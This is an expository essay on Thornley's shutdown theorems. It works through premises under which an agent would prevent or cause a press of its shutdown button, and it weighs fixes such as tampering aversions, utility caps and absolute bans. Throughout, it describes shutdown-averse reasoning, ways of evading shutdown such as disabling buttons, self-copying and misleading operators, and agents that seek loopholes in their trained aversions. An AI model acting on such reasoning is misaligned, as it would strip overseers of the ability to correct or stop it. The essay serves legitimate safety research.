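# Patience, button manipulation and probability: the premises of the shutdown theorems that a trained agent might give up

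## The shutdown problem and the three theorems

The shutdown problem is an engineering problem about artificial agents: how to build one that works competently towards a goal and still lets people switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states it as three requirements. The agent should

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
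3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

He calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to, and useful if it meets the third requirement. Shutdownable agents already exist, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which almost certainly doesn't know that people could turn it off and has no way to stop them. The problem arises with agents that know about the button and can prevent shutdown, for instance by disabling the button, copying themselves to another server or persuading their operators not to press it. Whether such an agent shuts down depends partly on its goals, and many goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

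Agents trained to always do what people want would shut down when people wanted them to. Thornley doesn't rely on this approach because training such agents has proved hard so far and may well stay hard. Shutdownable agents would also need to be useful, since developers might otherwise prefer to build useful agents that aren't shutdownable.

The shutdown problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which used it as a simple model of an agent's broader willingness to tolerate or assist outside correction. The paper studied expected-utility maximisers, which score each outcome with a number and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Its toy agent acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. One scoring rule applies if the button stays unpressed, and a second, which rewards shutting down,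 applies after a press. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely, and if the reward is too high, it will accept a loss to make a press more likely. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents, including many that no single scoring rule could describe, and they give conditions under which an agent with an incentive to tamper will do so. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to repair a broken button and build only successors that obey shutdown commands, whereas Thornley asks only that it shut down and leave the button alone.

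Soares and colleagues included the ban on causing a press in the second requirement because an agent that wants to be off, but cannot reach its own button, might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this ban because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Thornley proves his results for both preventing and causing a press, so a reader who agrees with Thorstad can worry less about the half of each theorem that concerns causing one.

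### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

In Thornley's framework, time moves in discrete steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is a full sequence of these states and actions, roughly one possible life of the agent. Because a trajectory includes the agent's past actions, the agent can care about what it did as well as what resulted.

A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. If an agent wrongly thinks its button is disconnected, its lottery differs from the one its operators would assign to it, and the agent will act on its own beliefs rather than theirs.

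Thornley defines three relations in terms of weak preference, which means liking one lottery at least as much as another. The agent *prefers* X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is *indifferent* between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. It has a *preferential gap* between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other. Indifference and preferential gaps are both ways to lack a preference, but the difference between them is important.

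A preferential gap differs from indifference because the lack of preference survives at least some improvements to one option. In his *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem*, Thornley imagines someone choosing between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills. That person is indifferent, and adding a fourth bill to either envelope settles the choice. The same person might also have no preference between a career in accountancy and a career in the circus at certain salaries. Adding one dollar to the accountant's salary would probably not settle that choice, so the person has a preferential gap between the two careers.

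Two further assumptions connect the theorems to behaviour. The first is that an agent's preferences are shorthand for how it acts, so the theorems do not depend on whether a neural network really wants anything. The second is that if an agent prefers one available action to another, it reliably does not take the less preferred one. Thornley's later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), defines preference by choice alone. An agent prefers X if it would pick X every time, and lacks a preference if it would pick at random. The theorems use the 2024 definitions, but the later one is easier to apply to a trained system. A tester who sees random choice between two options can improve one of them slightly and check whether the choice stays random.

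### The shutdown-influencing state

The First Theorem concerns shutdown-influencing states, in which the agent can Leave the button alone, try to Prevent its pressing, or try to Cause it. The agent's probabilities of a press after Prevent, Leave and Cause are f, g and h respectively, with 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. Either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or the button stays unpressed and the agent carries on. The choice of action changes only the probabilities of these two results, so tampering takes no time, energy or computation away from the agent's goal.

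The pressed lottery, P, is what the agent expects to happen if the button is pressed, and the unpressed lottery, U, is what it expects if the button stays unpressed.

Thornley's recurring example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has found 20 facts and expects to reach 100 if it keeps running, and that f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9. Pressing the shutdown button now would leave the total at 20.

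| Action | Probability of a press | Expected total of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 92 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 60 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 28 |

An agent that simply maximises expected facts will choose Prevent. This follows from the arithmetic, and Soares and colleagues had already covered such agents. Thornley asks how little one has to assume about the agent to get the same answer.

### The First Theorem

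He assumes six conditions.

- **Option Set Independence:** whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y does not depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses the prediction to work out which lottery each present action gives.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
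- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two things the agent is indifferent between leaves it indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Better Chances:** for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

Given these premises, an agent that prefers U to P in a shutdown-influencing state will reliably choose Prevent, and Thornley calls it shutdown-averse. An agent that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause, and he calls it shutdown-seeking. The proof, in short, is that each agent chooses the action that makes its preferred result more likely.

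The conditions don't include utilities, and even the slightest preference is enough, because nothing in the shutdown-influencing state gives the agent a reason to choose otherwise. The fact-finder would still choose Prevent if it expected staying on to yield 21 facts instead of 100.

Whether an agent violates Better Chances can depend on the condition's exact wording. Thorstad restates it as Monotonicity, using only weak preference and in one direction only. An agent that prefers running to being off could satisfy his version while being indifferent between a 10 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of a press. Such an agent would have no reason to choose Prevent reliably, and Thornley's version correctly counts it as violating the condition.

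The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P. If most useful agents were like this, there would be little to worry about.

### The Second Theorem

The Second Theorem is about how rare that lack of preference has to be. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds one condition:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other, so it has no preferential gaps.

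Thornley proves that if such an agent lacks a preference between two lotteries, X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the lack of preference must be indifference. The result then follows from transitivity. For example, if the agent prefers an improved X to X, and is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers the improved X to Y.

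Suppose, for example, that the fact-finder has six short trajectories, in which it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts before an early shutdown, and six long ones with the same totals. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least when comparing trajectories of the same length. Suppose it does, all the way from 0 to 5 in both groups. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. In how many of these pairs can the agent lack a preference?

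Suppose the agent is indifferent between the short trajectory with three facts and the long trajectory with one. It prefers the long trajectory with two facts to the long trajectory with one, so it must also prefer it to the short trajectory with three. By the same reasoning, it must prefer the short trajectory with three facts to the long trajectory with none. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, and vice versa. This means it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the rest it has a preference about when it shuts down.

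The more finely a complete agent distinguishes between totals, the smaller the share of pairs in which it can lack a preference. With 100 distinguishable totals in each group, there would be 10,000 pairs, and the agent could lack a preference in at most 100 of them. Thornley later called the wanted lack of preference a "knife edge".

This count does not directly predict behaviour, because it covers possible pairs, and an agent in use will meet some of them far more often than others. A real fact-finder would also have patchier preferences than the one in the example. Thornley acknowledges this, calling the example "unduly precise", and claims only that agents with many preferences between lives of the same length will also have many between lives of different lengths. That seems right, and it is enough to connect the two theorems, because an agent with many preferences about when it shuts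 down will often be in a position to act on one of them.

Starting from the desired behaviour leads to the same point. In the forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, the desired agent will spend resources to get from a poor outcome to a better one while its button is unpressed, but not to move between either of those outcomes and a third in which someone has pressed the button. The agent cannot be indifferent between the pressed outcome and both of the others, because then it would be indifferent between the poor outcome and the better one. The desired behaviour therefore involves a preferential gap.

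This is why Thornley's proposal gives up Completeness. In the 2025 paper he suggests training agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. A fact-finder trained this way would lack a preference in all 36 pairs but would still prefer five facts to four within either group. The forum post describes an agent with gaps in its preferences that causes a press in some cases and prevents one in others, which improves the unpressed outcomes without changing the overall chance of a press. Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference for a longer life will pass up good work that only a longer life would allow. Thornley has answers to the first worry, but the debate over Completeness is still open, so the other conditions are worth examining, if only as fallbacks.

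### The Third Theorem

In practice tampering with a button is seldom free. It uses time and computation that the agent could have spent on its goal, and one might hope that the expense would put the agent off. Thornley's Third Theorem is aimed at that hope. It assumes that a number, a utility, can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness return, along with two new conditions:

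- **Pareto Indifference:** the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- **Patience:** the agent gives up utility earlier for more utility later, and declines the reverse trade.

Thornley states Patience as a schema, which can be true of an agent in some cases and false in others. Minimal Patience requires it to be true in at least one case. Where it is true, the agent is willing to accept less utility at an earlier step either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one, and a more patient agent is willing to give up more.

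### Two questions for every condition

Thornley spells out so many conditions because he wants to use them as a checklist. An agent that meets them all will tamper with its button in the situations the theorems describe. So nobody can reasonably be more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than that it breaks at least one condition. But breaking a condition doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the button alone, because it might break the condition only in an irrelevant part of its preferences, or in a way that makes it resist shutdown by another route.

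He therefore asks of each condition whether we could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help to keep the agent shutdownable. In a first look that he calls "cursory", he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

Some of the conditions seem necessary for an agent to be useful. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and it is hard to imagine using it for anything. Thornley thinks Better Chances looks like a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. A useful agent could perhaps violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he does not see how that would keep it from tampering with the button.

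Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, worked out a proposal to add a correcting term to the agent's utilities so that a press and no press always come out equal. Thornley notes that such an agent would violate Option Set Independence, and thinks the idea shows some promise. But Soares and colleagues found that the version they examined makes the agent behave as though no one will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. The same agent will not accept even a trivial loss of utility to make sure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

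That leaves Completeness, which Thornley was already exploring, and two candidates he considers natural but insufficient. An agent could be trained to dislike tampering for its own sake, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, but he concludes that this can be at most part of a solution. He finds training an impatient agent promising, with the reservation that any degree of impatience makes the agent less shutdownable or less useful.

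The effect of violating a condition depends on which theorems rely on it. The Second and Third Theorems establish what the agent prefers, and only the First derives a reliable choice of Prevent or Cause from a preference. An agent that violates Better Chances, or that dislikes tampering, may therefore keep every preference about its own shutdown that the other two theorems give it, but may no longer act on those preferences. Impatience affects only the Third Theorem. Heavy discounting of the future shrinks the advantage of staying on, but as long as some advantage remains, an impatient agent that meets the First Theorem's six conditions will still choose Prevent wherever it can tamper without giving anything up.

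## How the First Theorem uses each premise

The proof of the First Theorem shows what each of its six conditions contributes.

Strictly, a shutdown-influencing state involves three pressed lotteries and three unpressed ones. A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, so choosing Prevent and then shutting down is a different trajectory from choosing Leave and then shutting down, even if everything else is the same.

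| Action | Probability of a press | What follows a press | What follows no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | f | P₁ | U₁ |
| Leave | g | P₂ | U₂ |
| Cause | h | P₃ | U₃ |

In Thornley's precise statement of the theorem, a preference in a single row determines which of the three actions the agent chooses. An agent that prefers the unpressed lottery in some row to the pressed lottery in the same row will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers the pressed lottery will reliably choose Cause.

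### The proof, step by step

The first step turns actions into lotteries. By Backward Induction, the agent treats

- Prevent as fP₁ + (1 − f)U₁,
- Leave as gP₂ + (1 − g)U₂, and
- Cause as hP₃ + (1 − h)U₃.

The first line describes a lottery that gives P₁ with probability f and U₁ otherwise, and the other two work the same way. The agent only has to think one timestep ahead, and its predictions don't have to be right.

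The second step, which Thornley calls Lemma 1, shows that the agent is indifferent among the three pressed lotteries and among the three unpressed ones. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, so each trajectory in P₁ has a match in P₂ with the same probability, and the two differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent or Leave. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation then implies that the agent is indifferent between each trajectory and its match.

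That doesn't yet make the agent indifferent between the lotteries, because an agent could be indifferent between individual trajectories and still care how a lottery mixes them. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries rules this out. The condition concerns sublotteries, which are parts of a lottery with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. For example, in the lottery 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z, the trajectories X and Y form a sublottery with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must also be indifferent between this lottery and 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z, because the two differ only in how they divide a probability of 0.5 between X and Y. Swapping every trajectory in P₁ for its match in P₂ is a shift of this kind, so the agent is indifferent between P₁ and P₂.

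The same reasoning gives a result that the proof uses later. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone and the probability of a press is still f, perhaps because its operators are away. Call this case, fP₂ + (1 − f)U₂, a lucky Leave. The agent is indifferent between a lucky Leave and Prevent, because the two have the same odds and matching results.

The third step, Lemma 2, uses Transitivity to show that a preference in one row of the table holds in every other row. Suppose the agent prefers U₁ to P₁. It is indifferent between U₁ and U₂, and between P₁ and P₂, so it must also prefer U₂ to P₂. The same reasoning applies to indifference. A preferential gap in the first row also means a gap in every other row, because a preference or indifference in any other row would imply the same one in the first.

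The proof now uses Better Chances for the first time: since the agent prefers U₂ to P₂ and f is lower than g, it prefers a lucky Leave to an ordinary Leave. It is indifferent between a lucky Leave and Prevent, so by Transitivity it prefers Prevent to Leave. The same argument with h in place of g shows that it also prefers Prevent to Cause. An agent reliably avoids an action if it prefers another available action, so only Prevent remains. If the agent prefers P₂ to U₂ instead, the same steps lead to Cause.

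The proof relies on Option Set Independence throughout, because it compares lotteries two at a time while the agent chooses among three. A lucky Leave isn't one of the agent's options. If the agent's preferences could change with the options available, we couldn't infer anything about its actual choice from how it ranks a lucky Leave.

### The fact-finder in numbers

An agent that maximises its expected number of facts satisfies all six conditions, so simple arithmetic should give the same answer as the proof. Let U and P now stand for the expected totals without and with a press, which are 100 and 20 for the fact-finder. If an action gives a probability p of a press, its value is

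pP + (1 − p)U = U − p(U − P).

This gives the same 92, 60 and 28 facts as before for Prevent, Leave and Cause. Subtracting the value of Leave from the value of Prevent gives the gain from preventing a press:

(g − f)(U − P) = (0.5 − 0.1) × (100 − 20) = 32.

The first factor is how far the agent can lower the probability that the button is pressed, and the second is how much it gains by staying on. The first is always positive in a shutdown-influencing state, so the choice depends only on whether U is greater than P. By this formula, Leave would be the better choice here only if what the agent loses by tampering, or its aversion to tampering, outweighed 32 facts.

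The values can also be reversed. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown might credit it with a total of 100 facts whenever someone presses the button, while staying on would bring its total to only 20. Prevent is then worth 28, Leave 60 and Cause 92. The agent gains (h − g)(P − U) = 32 by choosing Cause over Leave, so it tries to get its own button pressed.

If U and P are equal, the formula gives zero and all three actions are worth the same. The First Theorem doesn't apply, but the agent has no reason to choose Leave either. Ryan Carey discusses a case like this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on agents that learn their goals from people. One proposal he considers adjusts the reward for shutting down so that it always equals the reward the agent expects if it avoids shutdown. He objects that an agent kept exactly indifferent will often have no defined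 choice of action. He also points out that the agent might gain slightly by avoiding shutdown, because it might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. Even a slight gain would lead an otherwise indifferent agent to avoid shutdown.

Thornley's own proposal, an agent with preferential gaps between lives of different lengths, also needs something to break the tie. He relies on people making sure that tampering always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. In a state where tampering doesn't make it worse off, an agent that lacks a preference may pick Prevent at random.

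### Removing one premise at a time

Philosophers have disputed several of the six conditions. Thorstad cites Ken Binmore against Backward Induction, Larry Temkin against Transitivity, Amartya Sen against Option Set Independence, and Lara Buchak against independence, a stronger condition related to Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. He doesn't press any of these objections himself. They mostly concern what rationality requires, while an engineer wants to know whether a trained agent will satisfy the conditions. The theorem applies to any agent that does, even if a rational agent could violate all of them.

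**Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** Without this premise, Lemma 1 fails, because the agent may rank P₁ above or below P₂. An agent can break the premise by disliking tampering, as a designer would hope, or by enjoying it.

Suppose each attempt to tamper is worth five extra facts to the fact-finder. Prevent is now worth 97, Leave 60 and Cause 33, so the agent still chooses Prevent. Now suppose U and P are both 60. The ordinary fact-finder would have no preference among the three actions, but this one gets 65 from either Prevent or Cause and only 60 from Leave. It never leaves the button alone, even when the theorem gives no cause for concern. Breaking a premise therefore removes a proof that the agent will tamper, but it doesn't prove that the agent won't, and an agent that breaks a premise can be more dangerous than one the theorem covers.

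Without **Backward Induction**, the agent may not treat its actions as lotteries over U and P, in which case we can't infer its choice from its preferences between lotteries. Thornley says such an agent could hardly be useful, which seems right if it ignores consequences altogether. It wouldn't be especially safe either. If it chose among the three actions at random, it would tamper two times in three.

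But an agent could also break the condition by settling on a whole plan in advance and sticking to it, without asking at each step what it would choose next. Such an agent might be very useful, so the verdict looks too quick. Planning this way probably wouldn't stop the agent from manipulating the button, though. When it compares "prevent a press, then look for facts" with "leave the button alone, then look for facts", it is comparing the same two lotteries as before, and it still prefers the first. It might adopt and keep to a plan that leaves the button alone if it expected its operators to inspect its plans and run it only if it had such a plan. This would protect the button only as long as the operators could read the plans accurately, or the agent believed they could.

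**Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Without this premise, the second half of Lemma 1 fails. The agent is still indifferent between each trajectory and its match, but we can no longer conclude that it is indifferent between P₁ and P₂. Thornley doubted that giving up the premise would keep an agent from tampering.

Useful agents can violate this premise. An assistant might be indifferent between helping Ann first and helping Ben first, yet prefer tossing a coin to either, because the coin is fair. An agent that gives extra weight to its worst outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows, can violate it too. But neither example gives us a reason to expect a preference between P₁ and P₂. The proof only swaps trajectories for their matches at the same probabilities, so the two lotteries are equally fair and equally risky.

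The violation that would block the proof is much stranger. The agent would have to be indifferent between any certain life with tampering and the matching life without it, yet dislike tampering when it was unsure what would happen next. Such an agent might well leave its button alone. But this is in effect an aversion to tampering that appears only under uncertainty, and it is hard to see why training would produce that more easily than a plain aversion. So Thornley's doubt is justified, with the small correction that a violation could prevent tampering.

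Without **Transitivity**, we can't conclude that the agent prefers Prevent to Leave, even if it prefers a lucky Leave to an ordinary Leave and is indifferent between a lucky Leave and Prevent. Thornley had the same doubt here.

The proof uses Transitivity only to replace one side of a preference with something the agent likes equally. It never combines two strict preferences, so it isn't affected by the best-known violations of Transitivity, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. An agent with such circular preferences would still choose Prevent if it accepted the proof's replacements.

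To escape, the agent must refuse a replacement, which it can do if it ignores small differences. Suppose the fact-finder faces a single shutdown-influencing state, where U is 40 and P is 20. It dislikes tampering by the equivalent of five facts but ignores any difference smaller than six, so it counts as indifferent to tampering.

| Prospect | Value |
|---|---|
| Lucky Leave | 38 |
| Prevent, after subtracting the dislike | 33 |
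| Ordinary Leave | 30 |

The agent prefers a lucky Leave to an ordinary one because the difference is eight. It ignores the difference of five between a lucky Leave and Prevent, and the difference of three between Prevent and an ordinary Leave, so it has no preference for Prevent over Leave. It also violates Better Chances wherever a change in the odds is worth fewer than six facts. If U goes back up to 100, Prevent is worth 87 and Leave 60, and the agent chooses Prevent. This intransitivity therefore protects the button only when the agent has little to gain by tampering. Even then, the agent has no preference between the two, so it might not choose Leave.

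Without **Better Chances**, both lemmas still hold and only the final step fails. The agent still prefers U to P and sees that Prevent makes U more likely, but nothing follows about whether it prefers Prevent. Anyone who wants an agent that cares about shutdown without acting on it wants one that violates this premise.

**Option Set Independence.** Without this premise, the agent might prefer Prevent to Leave when those are its only options but lose that preference when Cause is also available. The proof's pairwise comparisons would then not determine what the agent chooses from all three. As with Better Chances, whether the theorem's conclusion still holds depends on the rule the agent follows instead.

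### Finding which premise a design breaks

The proof can also serve as a diagnostic for a proposed agent. The diagnostic starts with a shutdown-influencing state and a list of what the agent expects after each action, then goes through these questions in order. The questions assume that the agent prefers to stay on. For an agent that prefers shutdown, U and P swap places, as do Prevent and Cause, and a lucky Leave has probability h.

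1. **Does the agent prefer U₂ to P₂?** If it has no preference either way, the First Theorem doesn't apply, and the design depends on keeping that lack of preference. The Second Theorem then shows how rarely an agent with complete preferences can manage this.
2. **Does it rank its actions by the lotteries it predicts they will lead to?** If not, it breaks Backward Induction.
3. **Is it indifferent between two certain lives that differ only in whether it tampered?** If not, it breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.
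4. **Is it indifferent between Prevent and a lucky Leave?** If it passed question 3 and fails here, it breaks Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.
5. **Does it prefer a lucky Leave to an ordinary Leave?** If not, it breaks Better Chances.
6. **Does it prefer Prevent to an ordinary Leave when those are the only two options?** If it passed questions 4 and 5 and fails here, it breaks Transitivity.
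7. **Does it keep that preference when Cause is also available?** If not, it breaks Option Set Independence.

An agent that passes all seven questions prefers Prevent to Leave, so it won't reliably leave its button alone. If it fails one, the designer still has to work out which action it takes. For example, the agent that enjoys tampering fails question 3 but still chooses Prevent. It's worth repeating the calculation with U far above P, with P above U, and with the two equal, because a violation that makes the agent leave the button alone in one case may not do so in another.

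## Training an agent to dislike tampering with its button

Perhaps the most direct way to stop an agent from tampering with its shutdown button is to train it to dislike doing so. Such an agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

This premise is narrower than it may sound. Suppose the fact-finder compares three possible lives:

- **A:** it leaves the button alone, nobody presses it, and the agent finds 100 facts.
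- **B:** it tries to prevent a press, nobody presses the button, and the agent finds 100 facts.
- **C:** it leaves the button alone, someone presses it, and the agent finds 20 facts.

The premise requires the agent to be indifferent between A and B, which differ only in whether it tampered, but the agent can rank C anywhere. As Thornley points out, the agent can care whether someone presses the button. Even an agent that hated being switched off so much that it would rank C below A if both contained 100 facts could satisfy the premise.

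An agent can also satisfy the premise while having good reasons not to tamper. If it leaves the button alone to save its battery, or because it expects its operators to punish it for tampering, it is comparing lives that differ in more than the choice of action. These reasons disappear when tampering takes little energy and nobody will find out, but a terminal aversion would remain because the agent would dislike the attempt itself.

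The aversion also has to cover both Prevent and Cause, because designers will seldom know whether an agent would prefer the button pressed or unpressed in every state it might reach. For the original fact-finder, an aversion to Prevent alone would be enough, because Cause is already its worst option. But that aversion wouldn't restrain the agent that gets credit for 100 facts after a press, since that agent wants to choose Cause.

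### How strong the aversion has to be

Let m be the number of facts the agent would give up to avoid making one attempt at tampering. This lowers the value of Prevent and Cause by m and leaves the value of Leave unchanged. The agent therefore prefers Prevent to Leave when

(g − f)(U − P) > m,

and prefers Cause to Leave when (h − g)(P − U) > m.

Suppose m is 40 and P is 20, as before.

| Situation | Gain from Prevent | What the agent does |
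|---|---|---|
| U = 100, and Prevent lowers the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 | 32 | Leaves the button alone |
| U = 100, and Prevent lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05 | 72 | Prevents |
| U = 1,000, and Prevent lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 | 392 | Prevents |

In the last row, the agent now expects to find 1,000 facts if it stays on, perhaps because it has come across a large archive. The gain from tampering is almost ten times the aversion. At these probabilities, the aversion no longer prevents tampering once U passes 120.

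The middle row may be more worrying, because the agent's prospects haven't improved and the only change is that its operators have become very likely to switch it off. An aversion that works while a press is unlikely can fail once the operators have decided to press the button, which is when they most need the aversion to work.

Thornley objects that nobody understands AI systems well enough to determine how strong their aversions are. An aversion could stop an agent from tampering with its button throughout training but fail to stop it in deployment, when the agent finds a chance to achieve its goal to a greater degree than it ever could before. Patience makes this problem worse, because a patient agent gives more weight to what it could do later and may be willing to tamper despite its aversion.

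Designers could try to measure m by offering an agent larger and larger gains until it tampers. But if training has gone well, the agent won't tamper in any test. The designers will then learn only that m is at least as large as the biggest gain the agent believed it was offered, which tells them little about whether it would tamper for a gain ten times larger.

### Capping what the agent can gain

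A designer could instead limit the gain by keeping the agent's utility between 0 and some number B. Then U − P is at most B, and g − f is always less than 1, so the gain from Prevent is always less than B. The gain from Cause is also always less than B. An aversion of B is therefore strong enough for every shutdown-influencing state.

For example, the fact-finder might care only about its first 1,000 facts and have an aversion to tampering of 1,000. It would then not tamper for any archive, however large. If the agent really has these preferences, they answer the objection about strength.

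The cap makes the agent less useful, since it has no reason to look for a 1,001st fact. The designer could instead use a gentler curve that values n facts at 1,000n/(n + 1,000). The agent would then always prefer more facts, but the first thousand would be worth 500 and the second thousand only about 167. It would put less and less effort into large projects if it had any other use for the effort.

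It is also hard to know whether a trained agent's preferences have a cap. Developers can keep training rewards between 0 and 1,000, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent's preferences stop at 1,000. The agent may have learned to value something that was correlated with reward in training and has no upper limit.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works out a formal version of this repair. In his basic model, an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human to decide, or shut itself off. These options roughly correspond to Prevent, Leave and Cause. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, with the largest weight first:

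1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other two actions,
2. preserving access to the switch,
3. truthfulness,
4. caution about irreversible effects, and
5. ordinary usefulness, which can't go above B or below −B.

Waiting scores 2 more on deference than the alternatives, so an assistant that doesn't wait loses 2α₁, where α₁ to α₅ are the weights. Nayebi requires this loss to be larger than 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, the most the assistant could gain on truthfulness, caution and usefulness combined. The loss plays the same role as m. He proves that an assistant that maximises the weighted sum of these scores will always wait when it can, and will do nothing to change the chance that the switch works.

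Nayebi also considers an assistant that has learned its utilities with some error. The probability of a failure in a single decision is then at most a constant times that error, and the constant gets smaller as the margins between the weights grow. This bound is helpful, but the error is the largest gap between the learned and intended utilities in any possible history. To apply the bound, a developer would have to know that the assistant had learned the right values even for situations that never came up in training. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain unsolved. His construction shows how strong an aversion should be but doesn't establish whether training has produced it.

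### Banning tampering outright

Any finite aversion to tampering might turn out to be too small, so one alternative is to forbid tampering absolutely. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes agents that treat certain duties as absolute. Such an agent may well prefer that nobody presses its button, but it has a duty not to interfere with a press and another to comply with one, and no amount of value can outweigh either. It first compares its options by how well they uphold its duties, and considers their value only to break ties.

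In the archive example, an agent with this dislike won't choose Prevent if it recognises it as tampering, whether U is 1,000 or a billion. A problem arises when the agent isn't sure what will count as tampering, because almost anything it does could have some chance of interfering with the button. A software update might disconnect the button, and a progress report might mislead the person who decides whether to press it.

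A ban on actions that are certain to be tampering would permit an action with a 99 per cent chance of it, while a ban on any risk of tampering would leave the agent with nothing it could do. If the agent instead picks whichever action has the lowest risk, its goal will hardly affect its choices. An agent meant to gather facts would turn down a plan that yields 1,000 facts with a 0.10 per cent chance of tampering in favour of one that yields none with a 0.09 per cent chance. Even sitting idle may not be the safest choice, since operators tend to switch off idle machines and the agent has a duty not to cause anyone to press the button.

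Barrington recognises that absolute duties are hard to apply to risky choices, and suggests rounding. The agent works out the expected seriousness of the violation, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and treats options with the same rounded score as tied. Suppose certain tampering scores −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. An action with a 4 per cent chance of tampering has an expected score of −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the agent can still take it.

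But small risks add up. If the agent takes twenty independent actions, each with a 4 per cent chance of tampering, the chance that at least one tampers is about 56 per cent. Barrington notices the same problem with a killing split into many small risks, and suggests that the agent round more finely as it uses up its allowance. This would work for an agent that faces a few risky choices, but one that takes 10,000 actions and has to keep its total risk below 5 per cent must average less than 0.0005 per cent per action. Tiny differences in risk would then decide almost everything again.

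A large finite aversion works better when the risk of tampering is small. With m at 1,000, a 0.1 per cent chance of tampering lowers an option's expected value by the equivalent of one fact, which seldom matters. But doubt about what counts as tampering weakens a finite aversion too. If the agent thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that some clever way of avoiding shutdown counts as tampering, its expected aversion is 300 facts. It will then go ahead for a gain of 392, even though the cap was supposed to make this impossible.

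The designer could raise m to 100,000, so that a 1 per cent chance of tampering would deter the agent from pursuing any gain within the cap. But an ordinary action with a 0.1 per cent chance of tampering would then carry an expected penalty of 100 facts, and the agent would start refusing useful work. A stronger aversion can therefore make up for the agent's uncertainty about what tampering is, but it also makes the agent more timid about everything else. It won't deter the agent from using a method that the agent doesn't regard as tampering.

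### A general aversion or a set of specific ones

Thornley's other objection is that training may produce an aversion that doesn't cover every way of tampering with the button. He imagines developers putting an agent in an environment where it can block someone's access to the button. They reward it less when it blocks access than when it doesn't. After enough episodes, the agent reliably lets people press the button.

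The developers might be wrong to conclude that the agent has learned not to tamper, because there are many other ways to avoid being switched off, including misleading people, bargaining with them and getting other agents to help. Even if the developers trained against each of these as well and the agent passed every test, they couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it had learned a general aversion to button manipulation or a separate aversion to each method that came up in training.

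The two agents behave alike until a new method of manipulating the button becomes available, which the first will refuse to use and the second has no reason to refuse. Thornley argued in 2024 that nobody could tell which kind of agent training had produced. He also thought there was a real possibility that training would produce the second kind, because "button manipulation" seems to be a complicated concept with no simple formula.

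An agent with only specific aversions may also look for gaps in them. It still prefers to stay on, so it has a strong reason to find a way to stay on that its aversions don't cover. Barrington similarly says that his absolutist agents would be motivated to find loopholes in their duties. He concludes that an absolute ban turns the shutdown problem into the problem of specifying the duties precisely and training them into the agent properly. That is a fair description, but Thornley thinks nobody knows how to do either.

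### Good work also makes a press less likely

In the formal model, each action comes with a label that shows whether it is tampering. A developer who wants to reward or punish a real agent has to apply the labels, and it isn't easy to say what the criteria should be.

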